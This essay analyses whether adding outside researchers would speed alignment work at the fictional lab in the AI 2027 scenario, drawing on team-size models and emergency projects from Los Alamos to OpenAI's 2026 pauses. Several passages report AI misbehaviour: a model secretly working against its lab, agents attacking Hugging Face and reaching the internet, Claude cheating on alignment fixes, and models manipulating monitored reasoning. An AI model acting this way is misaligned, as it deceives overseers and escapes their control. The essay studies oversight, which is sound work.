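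Growth economists model research speed as proportional to N^λ (λ is lambda), where N is the number of researchers working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many people make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, each additional person contributes less than the one before. A fivefold team is 1.9 times as fast at λ = 0.4 and 3.6 times as fast at λ = 0.8, not counting time lost to teaching.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives coding labour an exponent, λ, of about 0.5, so five times as many coders contribute about 2.2 times as much. The value may differ for alignment researchers, who mostly need to choose and interpret experiments. The model treats skill at choosing experiments separately and assumes that researchers in the top 0.1 percent are 3.7 times as good at it as the median researcher. On those assumptions, recruiting outstanding researchers would matter more than quintupling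 the team.

If computing power stays fixed, the return to extra people falls further. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models AI progress as depending on (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ, where L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments, and α is the weight on labour. With C fixed, the exponent on labour is α times λ. If λ were 0.8 and α were 0.5, for example, the exponent would be 0.4, and a team five times as large would be only 1.9 times as fast.

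The assumptions in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) imply that this combined exponent is between about 0.1 and 0.35. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, described its inputs as basically educated guesses. The table compares these values with the exponents that the open-source results imply.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Speed of a team five times as large |
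|---|---|---|
| METR, with computing power fixed | 0.1–0.35 | 1.2–1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project, coding labour | 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| Gote and colleagues | 0.49–0.64 | 2.2–2.8 times |
| Sornette and colleagues | 1.32 | 8.4 times |

The last row is very unlikely to apply to OpenBrain, given the bias that Gut and Goldman found. The other rows centre on a factor of about two.

Teaching newcomers lowers these figures at first. The next table includes both teaching and diminishing returns. A newcomer who works at half an insider's rate counts as half a person, and the time insiders spend teaching is subtracted. All the rates are illustrative.

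| Stage of the first intake | Newcomer's output, compared with an insider's | Insider time each newcomer takes | Speed at λ = 0.4 | Speed at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad start | 10% | 25% | 0.7 times | 0.5 times |
| A good start | 25% | 10% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Partly up to speed | 50% | 5% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Fully up to speed | 100% | None | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |

A bad start would slow OpenBrain by up to half in the month when it has to expose Agent-4. It could reduce that risk by bringing in ten people in the first week and the other thirty over the rest of the month. If each newcomer needs a quarter of an insider's week, the first ten would take up the time of only two and a half insiders.

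### Why alignment research might divide well

The enlarged team in *AI 2027* pursues dozens of research agendas at once, which is the best reason to expect it to do better than the software evidence suggests. Someone training a lie detector doesn't need daily contact with someone studying how a model's goals change during training. Each group can run its own experiments and report its results, so the team avoids most of the communication that Brooks worried about.

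Parallel work is also especially valuable when nobody knows which approach will succeed. If each agenda had an independent 5 percent chance of working, ten agendas would give a 40 percent chance that at least one did, and fifty would give 92 percent. Real agendas aren't independent. Many rest on the same assumptions and could fail together, so outsiders help most if they bring different ones. Trammell makes a similar point about AI researchers, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

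OpenBrain's newcomers are mostly senior, so they can define a project and supervise themselves. They need much less of insiders' time than junior recruits would, although senior people learn a company's systems no faster.

Small teams also seem better suited to some kinds of research. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects for *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They called a work disruptive if later works cited it without also citing the earlier work it had built on. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same people's work in smaller and larger teams, so it wasn't simply that more original people preferred small ones.

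Their measure depends on citations gathered over years, so it can't show how fast a team solves an urgent problem. But it does suggest that OpenBrain should keep its fifty researchers in small groups while looking for a new approach. Faithful chain of thought, by contrast, is an existing idea that needs development, so a larger group would suit the work on Safer-2. The second intake arrives when that work is well under way, so it fits this pattern better than the first.

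### One pool of computing power and one decision

Dozens of agendas still have to share the same computers. If ten projects became fifty and the computing power for alignment stayed the same, each project would have a fifth as much. Researchers would wait longer for results or run smaller experiments, which may not show how a frontier model would behave.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the supporting research for AI 2027, estimates that AIs able to write code about 100 times as fast would speed up AI research as a whole only about fivefold. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. A larger alignment team would face similar delays, although more people could discuss different results at the same time.

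Shutting down Agent-4 eases the shortage by freeing the computers that ran its 300,000 copies, and the November merger brings in most of the rivals' computing power before the second intake arrives. The shortage would therefore be worst in October, when OpenBrain still has to train Safer-1 on whatever computing power it can spare. The investigation would suffer less, because questioning frozen copies of Agent-4 needs far less computing power than training.

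The best team size may also shrink as AI agents become more capable. It does in a simplified mathematical model by Liang (2026), because human judgement remains the slow step however fast the agents work.

OpenBrain eventually has to use these research agendas to decide how to train its next model. It can test many ideas on small models, but only a few at full scale. If thirty groups each submitted a proposal and a panel spent half a day on each, the reviews alone would take three working weeks, most of the time available in October. AIs could summarise the proposals, but by then OpenBrain has good reason to distrust its best AI.

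A quick first screening would leave time to examine five or six proposals properly, but it might reject the right one. The reviewers should include both insiders and outsiders with no stake in OpenBrain's earlier methods. But a panel small enough to decide within days would have only about ten members, as many as the alignment team had before anyone joined. The other forty researchers could influence the choice only if those ten took their objections seriously.

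## How fast have past emergency projects absorbed experts?

Emergency projects have taken in several dozen experts within a few months, and one got a failing system working again less than six weeks after outside help arrived. None of the six cases below clearly took in experts as fast as OpenBrain, which adds several hundred in a month before January 2028. The two wartime projects grew to thousands of people, but over years.

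### Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945

At the start of 1943, Los Alamos, the New Mexico site chosen for designing the atomic bomb, had a director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, but almost no scientists. He spent the next three months traveling the country to recruit them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They began arriving in mid-March from at least nine universities, the National Bureau of Standards and the Met Lab, a wartime laboratory in Chicago that worked on plutonium. About fifty physicists and engineers had come by April, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. OpenBrain's first intake is slightly smaller, but it has one month instead of the roughly four that Oppenheimer needed.

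Oppenheimer had to bargain with some of the scientists he recruited to Los Alamos. Robert Bacher agreed to come but promised to resign if the army put the scientists into uniform, which it never did. Isidor Rabi refused to move and became a consultant instead. OpenBrain, the fictional lab in AI 2027, could similarly let its critics set conditions for joining or work as consultants.

According to Physics Today's *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, few of the new arrivals knew much about the programme as a whole. Robert Serber did, because he had attended a workshop on bomb design at Berkeley the previous summer. In the first two weeks of April he gave five lectures on what physicists then knew about fission and how a bomb might work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, his colleague Edward Condon wrote them up, and every scientist who joined later received the notes.

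The notes from Serber's lectures came to 24 pages. OpenBrain's AIs could produce something similar overnight, but it might not help newcomers as much. Serber's listeners could use everything they had already learned about neutrons, because neutrons behave the same in New Mexico as in Chicago. A researcher who has studied other companies' models can't assume that Agent-4 works the same way.

Oppenheimer also let departments share technical information. According to Intel Today's blog post *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017), this made the staff better at solving problems and gave them a stronger sense of urgency, but the post offers no measurements. Although guards and mail censors closed the laboratory to the outside world, scientists inside could discuss almost any problem with each other. OpenBrain's silo could work the same way, which would help forty newcomers learn much faster.

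The wartime army was willing to let people in first and settle doubts about them later. New staff reported to an office in Santa Fe, where Dorothy McKibbin gave them temporary passes and arranged their transport to the laboratory, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. Those passes only got people through the gate, but the army was flexible about clearances too. Oppenheimer had been running the laboratory for months when General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, ordered his clearance in July 1943. Security officers had objected to Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives, but Groves overruled them because he considered Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project". Today's rules on adverse information would make it harder to give someone with such ties a temporary clearance.

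Los Alamos also took in about two dozen British scientists. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in August 1943 to pool their countries' atomic research, and the first of the British arrived that December. Otto Frisch, a refugee from Austria, became a British citizen within about a week so that he could go. The British needed less teaching than most recruits because they had been working on the same problem for years. In AI 2027, the alignment teams of OpenBrain's rivals also have experience with the problem when they join after the November merger.

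Groves accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists were trustworthy. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, arrived in August 1944 and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, a young American whom the project had vetted itself, also gave the Soviets the design. Slower vetting might not have caught either man. Open discussion across departments helped newcomers learn, but it also let both spies learn more than they could have if the departments had been kept apart.

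The laboratory completed its first nuclear experiment in July 1943, three months after Serber's lectures, and confirmed that plutonium gives off enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A working bomb took 27 months from the lectures. Halfway through, the scientists discovered that their simplest design would not work with plutonium. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a different design within weeks, but by then most of the senior people had been there for a year.

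By 1945 the staff, including technicians and soldiers, had passed 2,000, about forty times the number who gathered in April 1943. OpenBrain's alignment team grows by a similar factor, from ten people to perhaps 350, in three months.

### The list behind Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, found its first experts faster than Los Alamos because it had chosen them before the war. Alastair Denniston, who ran the government's codebreaking school, began preparing in 1937. He asked academics who had broken codes in the First World War to recommend colleagues, and kept a list of what he called "men of the professor type". The Treasury agreed in advance to pay for 56 senior recruits and 30 women who knew foreign languages.

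Denniston also invited people on the list to short courses, which gave them a rough idea of the work and let them look out for other candidates among their friends. Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, attended one of these courses and worked on the German Enigma cipher part-time. Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, and he reported to Bletchley the next day.

Vetting relied mostly on personal recommendation. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician on the list, recruited his own students and friends, including the chess players Stuart Milner-Barry and Hugh Alexander. This brought in very able people quickly, but mostly from the same few colleges. It also failed to keep out John Cairncross, a Cambridge graduate who joined in 1942 and gave decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union.

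Bletchley read its first wartime Enigma messages in January 1940, four and a half months after Turing arrived. It had a big head start because Polish mathematicians had broken earlier versions of Enigma and explained their methods to the British in July 1939. Bletchley began reading the German air force's main cipher regularly in May 1940, and the navy's in 1941.

About 200 people worked at Bletchley at the outbreak of war and about 9,000 by early 1945. Most of the later recruits were women who operated machines, typed, translated and kept the indexes rather than breaking codes. In October 1941 the codebreakers Turing, Welchman, Alexander and Milner-Barry wrote to Churchill that a shortage of clerks and typists was holding up their work, and Churchill ordered his staff to give them what they needed. At OpenBrain the AIs would do much of this supporting work, so a few dozen experts might accomplish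 more than the same number could in 1940.

Bletchley also shows that a project can absorb people without Oppenheimer's openness. Staff in one hut often didn't know what people in the next one did. The work suited this arrangement because it ran in stages, with each group passing its results to another. Alignment research in October 2027 would be much less settled, so OpenBrain couldn't divide it as neatly.

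A government could copy the advance list more easily than any other part of this history. Denniston needed a few colleagues' advice, a promise of money and some short courses. An official who did the same for alignment today would know whom to call, who had said yes and who was likely to get a clearance. Someone would have to keep the list current, though, because researchers often change jobs.

### Why HealthCare.gov escaped Brooks's law

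HealthCare.gov is the US government website where people in most states buy health insurance. It broke down on the day it opened, 1 October 2013, but worked well for most users two months later. The US health department's inspector general interviewed 86 people for a case study, HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), which describes the rescue in detail.

For about three weeks, extra people made little difference. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), and its contractors added staff before and after the launch, but nobody coordinated them. Each contractor monitored only its own part of the system, from its own command centre, although the parts depended on each other. The federal government also shut down for lack of funding on the morning of the launch, and some key offices lost two thirds of their staff for 16 days.

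On 22 October the health department announced new leadership for the repair of HealthCare.gov. Around the same time, the government's chief technology officer recruited several leaders and engineers from top technology firms who had not helped build the site. Others came from CMS and its contractors, and most of the additional staff joined within three weeks. The site was working 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month.

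Brooks's law had little effect here because the project had few outsiders and many insiders to teach them. The original programmers stayed and worked beside the newcomers, who could ask about anything they didn't understand. OpenBrain would have the opposite ratio, with forty newcomers and ten people to answer their questions.

The outsiders also supplied a view of the whole system, which the existing staff badly lacked. In the early days, one of them recalled, the team often learned from CNN that the site was down. CMS bought monitoring tools, hired one contractor to coordinate the others, and moved people into a single command centre. Managers assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. One group worked on speed and capacity, and another on defects in the code. Much of the gain came from making better use of people already there.

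CMS also chose its task well. It decided with the outsiders to repair the existing software because a new system would have taken too long, and it postponed some features for a year. Part of the improvement had little to do with staff. The site's hosting company increased its computing capacity by mid-November, and progress then accelerated.

The next change of staff was much slower. In January 2014 the consulting firm Accenture began to replace CGI Federal, the main software contractor. Accenture's staff shadowed and supported CGI's until the end of February, took the lead in March, and had full charge in April. Although Accenture already had experience with several state insurance websites, it took about three months to take over the software, whereas a few troubleshooters had helped transform the software's performance in less than six weeks. This fits the earlier distinction between investigating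 a model and designing one.

Some of the people who carried out the rescue slept in nearby hotels and worked 24-hour shifts, and some key staff later left the agency or moved to other programmes to escape the strain. OpenBrain's alignment team would have to keep up a similar effort from October to April, three times as long as the rescue.

HealthCare.gov's team could see every day whether its repairs had worked, because a website can't fake good behaviour as Agent-4 can. The October investigation resembles that rescue more than the work on Safer-2 does, because researchers can at least see when frozen copies of a model contradict each other.

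### A British team built from one researcher

The British government set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. At the time, the department that housed it employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported in September that after 11 weeks its team had more than 50 years of combined experience. The recruits had worked at organisations including DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research. By 30 October, 18 weeks after the start, the team's combined experience had reached 150 years, according to the Taskforce's second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

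Measuring the Taskforce's growth in years of experience makes it look more dramatic than counting people would. The first headcount came in February 2024, when the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute and, after almost eight months, had taken on 23 technical researchers. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported that the team then had 168 years of experience. That is about seven years each. If the average was the same earlier, the team had roughly seven researchers after 11 weeks and twenty after 18 weeks.

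A determined government therefore needed about four months to find half as many people as OpenBrain finds in one month. It was hiring from a much smaller field than today's, and it couldn't match company salaries. Ian Hogarth, the chair, said the hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join. In place of high pay, he offered them the chance to do important work in the public interest. OpenBrain could offer that too, along with high pay and access to the world's most advanced model, so it should recruit faster.

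Hiring slowed sharply after the first few months, and the total rose by only 18 years between November and January. Hogarth described this as a period of consolidation after the international summit that the Taskforce had helped to prepare. Two prominent early recruits also stepped back. David Krueger returned to academic work after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, announced as a research director in October, moved to a looser collaboration. People who can join at once may be free to do so because they don't intend to stay, but that matters little to a company that needs help for six months.

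Good people attracted others, but this took months. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth and his colleagues that they might never hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, then at Google DeepMind. Irving joined seven months later, in February 2024. A company trying to hire forty people in October couldn't wait that long for one appointment to encourage the next.

The Taskforce made up for its small staff by borrowing people from other organisations. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and the founders of one non-profit came on secondment. The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October, including Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and more than 20 by February. Each agreement gave it access to a team that already knew how to work together. OpenBrain could do the same, though secrecy would make the agreements more difficult.

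The team presented its first demonstrations of AI risks at the summit on 1 November, just over four months after it started. By February it was testing unreleased models. It published its first technical results in May 2024, when it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models by that November. All these figures come from the organisation's own announcements, which it also used to attract recruits, so they present its progress in a favourable light.

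The researchers had to create their tests and software from scratch and negotiate for access to companies' models, whereas OpenBrain's newcomers would have all of these from the start. But the researchers didn't have to learn somebody else's system, and nobody had to stop urgent work to teach them.

### What OpenAI did with its own staff

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the closest precedent in subject matter. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by that date. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning smarter-than-human AI within four years.

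The team grew out of OpenAI's existing alignment group and also hired from outside. In December, five months after the announcement, it published experiments on whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the far more capable GPT-4, GPT-4 still performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The setup was a simple stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI, and it gave a useful early result. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers, which let it draw on people without employing them.

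OpenAI never delivered the promised computing power, according to people who spoke to Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it and moved the remaining members to other groups.

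Departures continued, and that summer Kokotajlo, who had also left, estimated that nearly half of the about 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of highly capable AI were gone. He told Fortune (2024) that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what they could publish. He was a critic and couldn't speak for everyone who resigned, but his account is consistent with Leike's.

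Superalignment failed after it had found good people and given them time to produce something. It depended on leaders who could quietly decide that other work needed the computing power more. OpenBrain's newcomers would depend on a committee that could change its mind, so they could rely more on a promise of computing power if someone outside the company could check that it was kept.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the closest real events so far to the slowdown in AI 2027. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks) on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company announced the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This was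 the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

According to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME that the company's slowdown had redirected a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring. TIME's own summary, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), mentions only a shift of resources towards safety. Neither article gives the number of researchers, so the transfer could have involved twenty or several hundred. It is also unclear how many worked on alignment itself, because much of what the company described was security engineering.

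There is no sign that outside researchers joined the staff. The August announcement mentions only an intention "to involve external organizations". The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research came in around that time, but only as visitors.

The second pause began after an agent in training reached the public internet on 20 September through a gap in OpenAI's filters. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences by attacking them again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's published explanation covers the technical fault, and the available accounts don't mention staff transfers or new recruits.

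In a real emergency, OpenAI turned first to its own staff, who knew its systems and could start the same day. This supports the idea of retraining OpenBrain's own capabilities researchers. It is weaker evidence that a company would refuse outside help, because OpenAI's immediate problems were network security and monitoring, where it had plenty of skilled staff, and it hadn't concluded that its best model was secretly working against it.

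### What the fast projects had in common

| Project | Starting team | Experts taken in | First useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | A director and a few colleagues | About 50 in four months | Three months after the opening lectures |
| Bletchley Park | About 200 staff | People on the list, from the first days of war | Four and a half months |
| HealthCare.gov | CMS and its contractors | Several outsiders, plus other staff, within weeks | Less than six weeks |
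| UK Taskforce | One researcher | About 20 in 18 weeks | Just over four months |
| Superalignment | OpenAI's alignment group | No reliable figure | Five months |
| OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's research staff | Internal transfers, number unpublished | New safeguards in about a month |
| *AI 2027*, first intake | Ten researchers | About 40 in a month | Within the same month |

The two projects that produced results fastest were repairing something with its original builders still present. Projects that had to create a new method or organisation took three to five months to produce a first result, even with exceptional recruits. The first intake of outside researchers could plausibly work as quickly as the repair projects when investigating Agent-4. If they also took three to five months to produce a first result on a new training method, they would make their first real contribution between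 January and March 2028, when Safer-2 is already finished or nearly so. AI assistants like OpenBrain's, which none of these projects had, could shorten that time considerably.

Recruiters moved fastest when they already knew whom they wanted, and nobody found top experts quickly by advertising. Denniston had his list, Oppenheimer knew most of the leading physicists, and the Taskforce asked its first recruits and friends in the field to persuade others. Alignment is a small enough field for OpenBrain's ten researchers to recruit this way too, though they would risk choosing people who think as they do.

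Someone with authority also cleared obstacles in every successful case. Groves overruled his security officers, Churchill found the typists, and the White House took a daily interest in the insurance website. OpenBrain's Oversight Committee would find this harder because it is so narrowly divided.

The successful projects also had reliable ways to tell whether their work was right. A correctly broken message turns into readable German, and a working bomb explodes. Managers at Bletchley could therefore take chances on unproven people and soon find out who was good. Alignment researchers have no test that conclusive, so OpenBrain might keep following a persuasive newcomer who was wrong.

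### The mobilisations nobody remembers

These cases are a poor sample of emergency projects. Historians write about Los Alamos and Bletchley because they succeeded, and both had years to recover from mistakes. Suppose half of all such projects fail, and people remember every success but only one failure in ten. Then about 91 percent of the remembered projects (10 out of every 11) would be successes.

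Health insurance websites are a rare case in which we can examine failures as well as a success. In the same season that HealthCare.gov broke down, the sites built by Oregon, Nevada, Maryland and Massachusetts also went badly wrong. Maryland and Massachusetts brought in Optum, the owner of the contractor that coordinated the federal repair. All four states eventually abandoned their systems and either bought replacements or moved to HealthCare.gov. They had less money and less attention from the White House than the federal project, so the comparison isn't exact. But Maryland and Massachusetts needed a different system even after Optum's help, so looking only at HealthCare.gov, which was rescued within two months, would exaggerate how well bringing in experts works.

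## What can more people add when AIs do most of the research?

More people could add judgement that OpenBrain can't safely get from its AIs. By October 2027 in *AI 2027*, the AIs produce far more research than any number of recruits could, but a misaligned AI would have a motive to mislead people about whether the next model is safe. A few dozen careful readers who don't all think alike could help a great deal in judging its safety until about January 2028. After that they would help much less, because the AIs soon do research that people can't follow.

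### Why judgement is scarce

OpenBrain's researchers read experiment reports and safety cases, argue about them and decide what to do next. An AI could read the same documents in seconds, but OpenBrain can't rely much on its approval if it may be misaligned. Research results are now easy to produce, so progress depends on how many of them OpenBrain has good reason to believe.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which describes how the company's staff use AI agents, similarly predicts that as automation advances in real research, the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become an important bottleneck.

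The alignment plan in an appendix to *AI 2027* depends heavily on people judging one model, Safer-2, correctly. People can read Safer-2's reasoning themselves, but not Safer-3's, because its design is closer to Agent-4's. They therefore rely on Safer-2 to oversee Safer-3, and each later model oversees the next. If people wrongly conclude in January that Safer-2 is aligned, every later check depends on that mistake. The second intake joins just as careful reading of Safer-2's reasoning matters most.

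People could also still help choose experiments during those months. According to a footnote, a speed-up above roughly 25 times requires AIs with better "research taste" than the best humans, meaning skill at deciding which experiments to run and what to learn from them. Safer-1, at 20 times, is just below that threshold. Safer-3, at 200 times, is so far above it that a person who overruled its choice of experiment would usually make the research worse.

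### Could fifty people keep up?

Safer-1 works so fast that neither ten people nor fifty could read all of a month's results, so the first intake of outside researchers might seem to make no difference. By April 2028, even the scenario's alignment team is hopelessly behind, and the AIs tutor the technical staff "at a maddeningly slow rate".

Most results don't need a careful human reader, but people have to examine the few that support a major decision, such as which training method to use for Safer-2. The number of results they can examine grows almost in proportion to the number of readers, because two people can read two reports at once with little coordination. Returns therefore diminish more slowly when a lab adds readers than when it adds researchers.

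The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that:

- at Safer-1's pace, the AIs write 2,000 experiment reports a month, of which 100 bear on a major decision;
- Safer-3 is ten times as fast and produces ten times as many of both;
- two people read each important report independently, taking two days each;
- everyone spends ten working days a month on reading.

| Readers | Important reports they can cover in a month | Share at Safer-1's pace | Share at Safer-3's pace |
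|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 125 | All | 12.5% |
| 350 | 875 | All | 87.5% |

On these assumptions, the first intake would let people read all of the important reports instead of a quarter of them. The next 300 people would add little at Safer-1's pace unless OpenBrain wanted more than two opinions on each report. At Safer-3's pace, even 350 people would be too few to keep up, and by then they might not understand the reports.

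The calculation also assumes that somebody can pick out the 100 important reports. If the AIs choose them, a misaligned AI could leave out the report that would expose it, so readers would also have to check a random sample of the other 1,900.

Extra readers also don't make each reading faster. During the two days that people spend on a report, Safer-1 makes forty days of ordinary progress, and Safer-3 would make more than a year's. The AIs can work on other questions in the meantime, but OpenBrain has to delay any step that depends on the result of the review, so careful review is useful only while the company is willing to wait.

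### Where AI research still needs people

Real AI research is much slower than OpenBrain's. Anthropic's research pace has only about doubled in a year, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Today's reviewers therefore have a far easier job than OpenBrain's would.

AI agents already do much of the routine work. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October 2026 its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model.

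People continue to do most of the judging. In September, OpenAI wrote that its staff still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

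These figures describe what people do now, which may be more than they need to do. A company might keep decisions for its staff out of caution or habit. OpenAI also used an AI to classify which tasks had succeeded, so its measure of how much help the agents need relies partly on an AI's judgement. The figures may soon be out of date, too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

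People also need to check what AIs write about the results of their research. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack found serious mistakes in their AI analysts' work, so OpenBrain's reviewers would have to look at the underlying data as well as the summaries, which takes much longer. Knowing the particular question would help. A newcomer who has spent years on lie detectors could review a report on them well, but might be no better than a capable non-specialist at reviewing one on training data.

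AIs can already do some alignment research once somebody has identified the problem. The technology news digest Four Signals reports in *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) that Claude fixed all ten failures in one piece of safety research but tried to cheat 2.4 percent of the time. Repairing a known failure is easier than finding an unknown one because a researcher can test whether the repair worked.

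If only 2.4 percent of the 1,900 less important reports in the illustration involved cheating, OpenBrain's reviewers would have about 46 such reports to find. After covering the important reports, fifty readers would have 100 working days left between them, enough to have one person read each of 50 others chosen at random. They would have about a 70 percent chance of picking at least one that involved cheating, though they would still have to recognise it. The original ten readers would have no days left for these checks.

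### What people can't read themselves

The largest searches are already far too large for any human team to do. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident.

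Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At ten minutes each, 350 people would have needed more than two years to read the flagged transcripts.

Extra people can't replace the AI in a search like this, but they can decide what to look for, read a sample of what the AI dismissed, and ask which records are missing. The August discovery suggests that outsiders may help even before they start reading, because insiders have to organize the records for them.

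People also need evidence that they can interpret. In the scenario, OpenBrain's reviewers rely on Safer-1's written reasoning. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that monitoring real models' reasoning was becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating it. If Safer-1 learned to do this, the same text could mislead all 350 readers.

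### When many judges count as a few

Suppose each researcher estimates how likely Safer-2 is to be misaligned, and OpenBrain takes the average. Many of their errors cancel out if the errors are unrelated, but averaging doesn't help much if the researchers learned from the same teachers and read the same evidence, because they are then likely to err in the same direction.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n judges has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The group is therefore as accurate as this number of independent judges:

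n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula assumes that the judges are equally good and that ρ is the average correlation across all pairs. The values of ρ below are illustrations.

| Number of judges | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| 350 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 20.0 |

If the correlation between people's errors (ρ) is 0.3, going from ten people to fifty reduces the typical error of their average judgment by only 8 percent. If ρ is 0.05, it reduces the error by 31 percent. The average of ten people at ρ = 0.05 has less than half the error variance of the average of 350 people at ρ = 0.3.

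How OpenBrain recruits could therefore matter more than how many people it recruits. Suppose the errors of its ten existing researchers have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, which makes the group equivalent to 2.7 independent judges. Recruiting forty friends who share their outlook, and whose errors are equally correlated, would raise that to 3.2. Recruiting ten outsiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 with everyone else's would raise it to 6.5. Forty such outsiders would raise it to 12.8, almost five times the starting value and close to the "quintupling" in the scenario.

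The same formula shows why OpenBrain can't get a reliable verdict by asking many copies of one AI. Copies of a model share its training, so their errors would be very similar. At ρ = 0.9, even an unlimited number of copies would be worth only 1.1 independent judges. Deliberate deception would be worse, because the copies could all favour the same false answer.

Real outsiders may be less independent than they look. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that AI companies give embedded evaluators such as METR access like an employee's. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would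 probably disqualify METR.

Close ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and OpenBrain would probably find them among its forty recruits too. Friends don't necessarily make the same mistakes, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. OpenBrain could preserve some independence by having newcomers write down their estimates and reasons before they talk to the existing team.

The formula also leaves out the effect of a good argument. If one researcher finds a flaw in Safer-2's safety case and can demonstrate it, the other 349 may change their minds, and then there is no need to average their opinions. A large and varied group is more likely to include someone who can find such a flaw. Averages matter more for questions that nobody can settle with a demonstration, which may include whether a very capable model is aligned.

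### Agreeing for different reasons

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic safety argument shows how complex the reasoning behind a simple verdict can be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Misalignment is one of three threats covered in the report, which is 186 pages long according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post explaining it.

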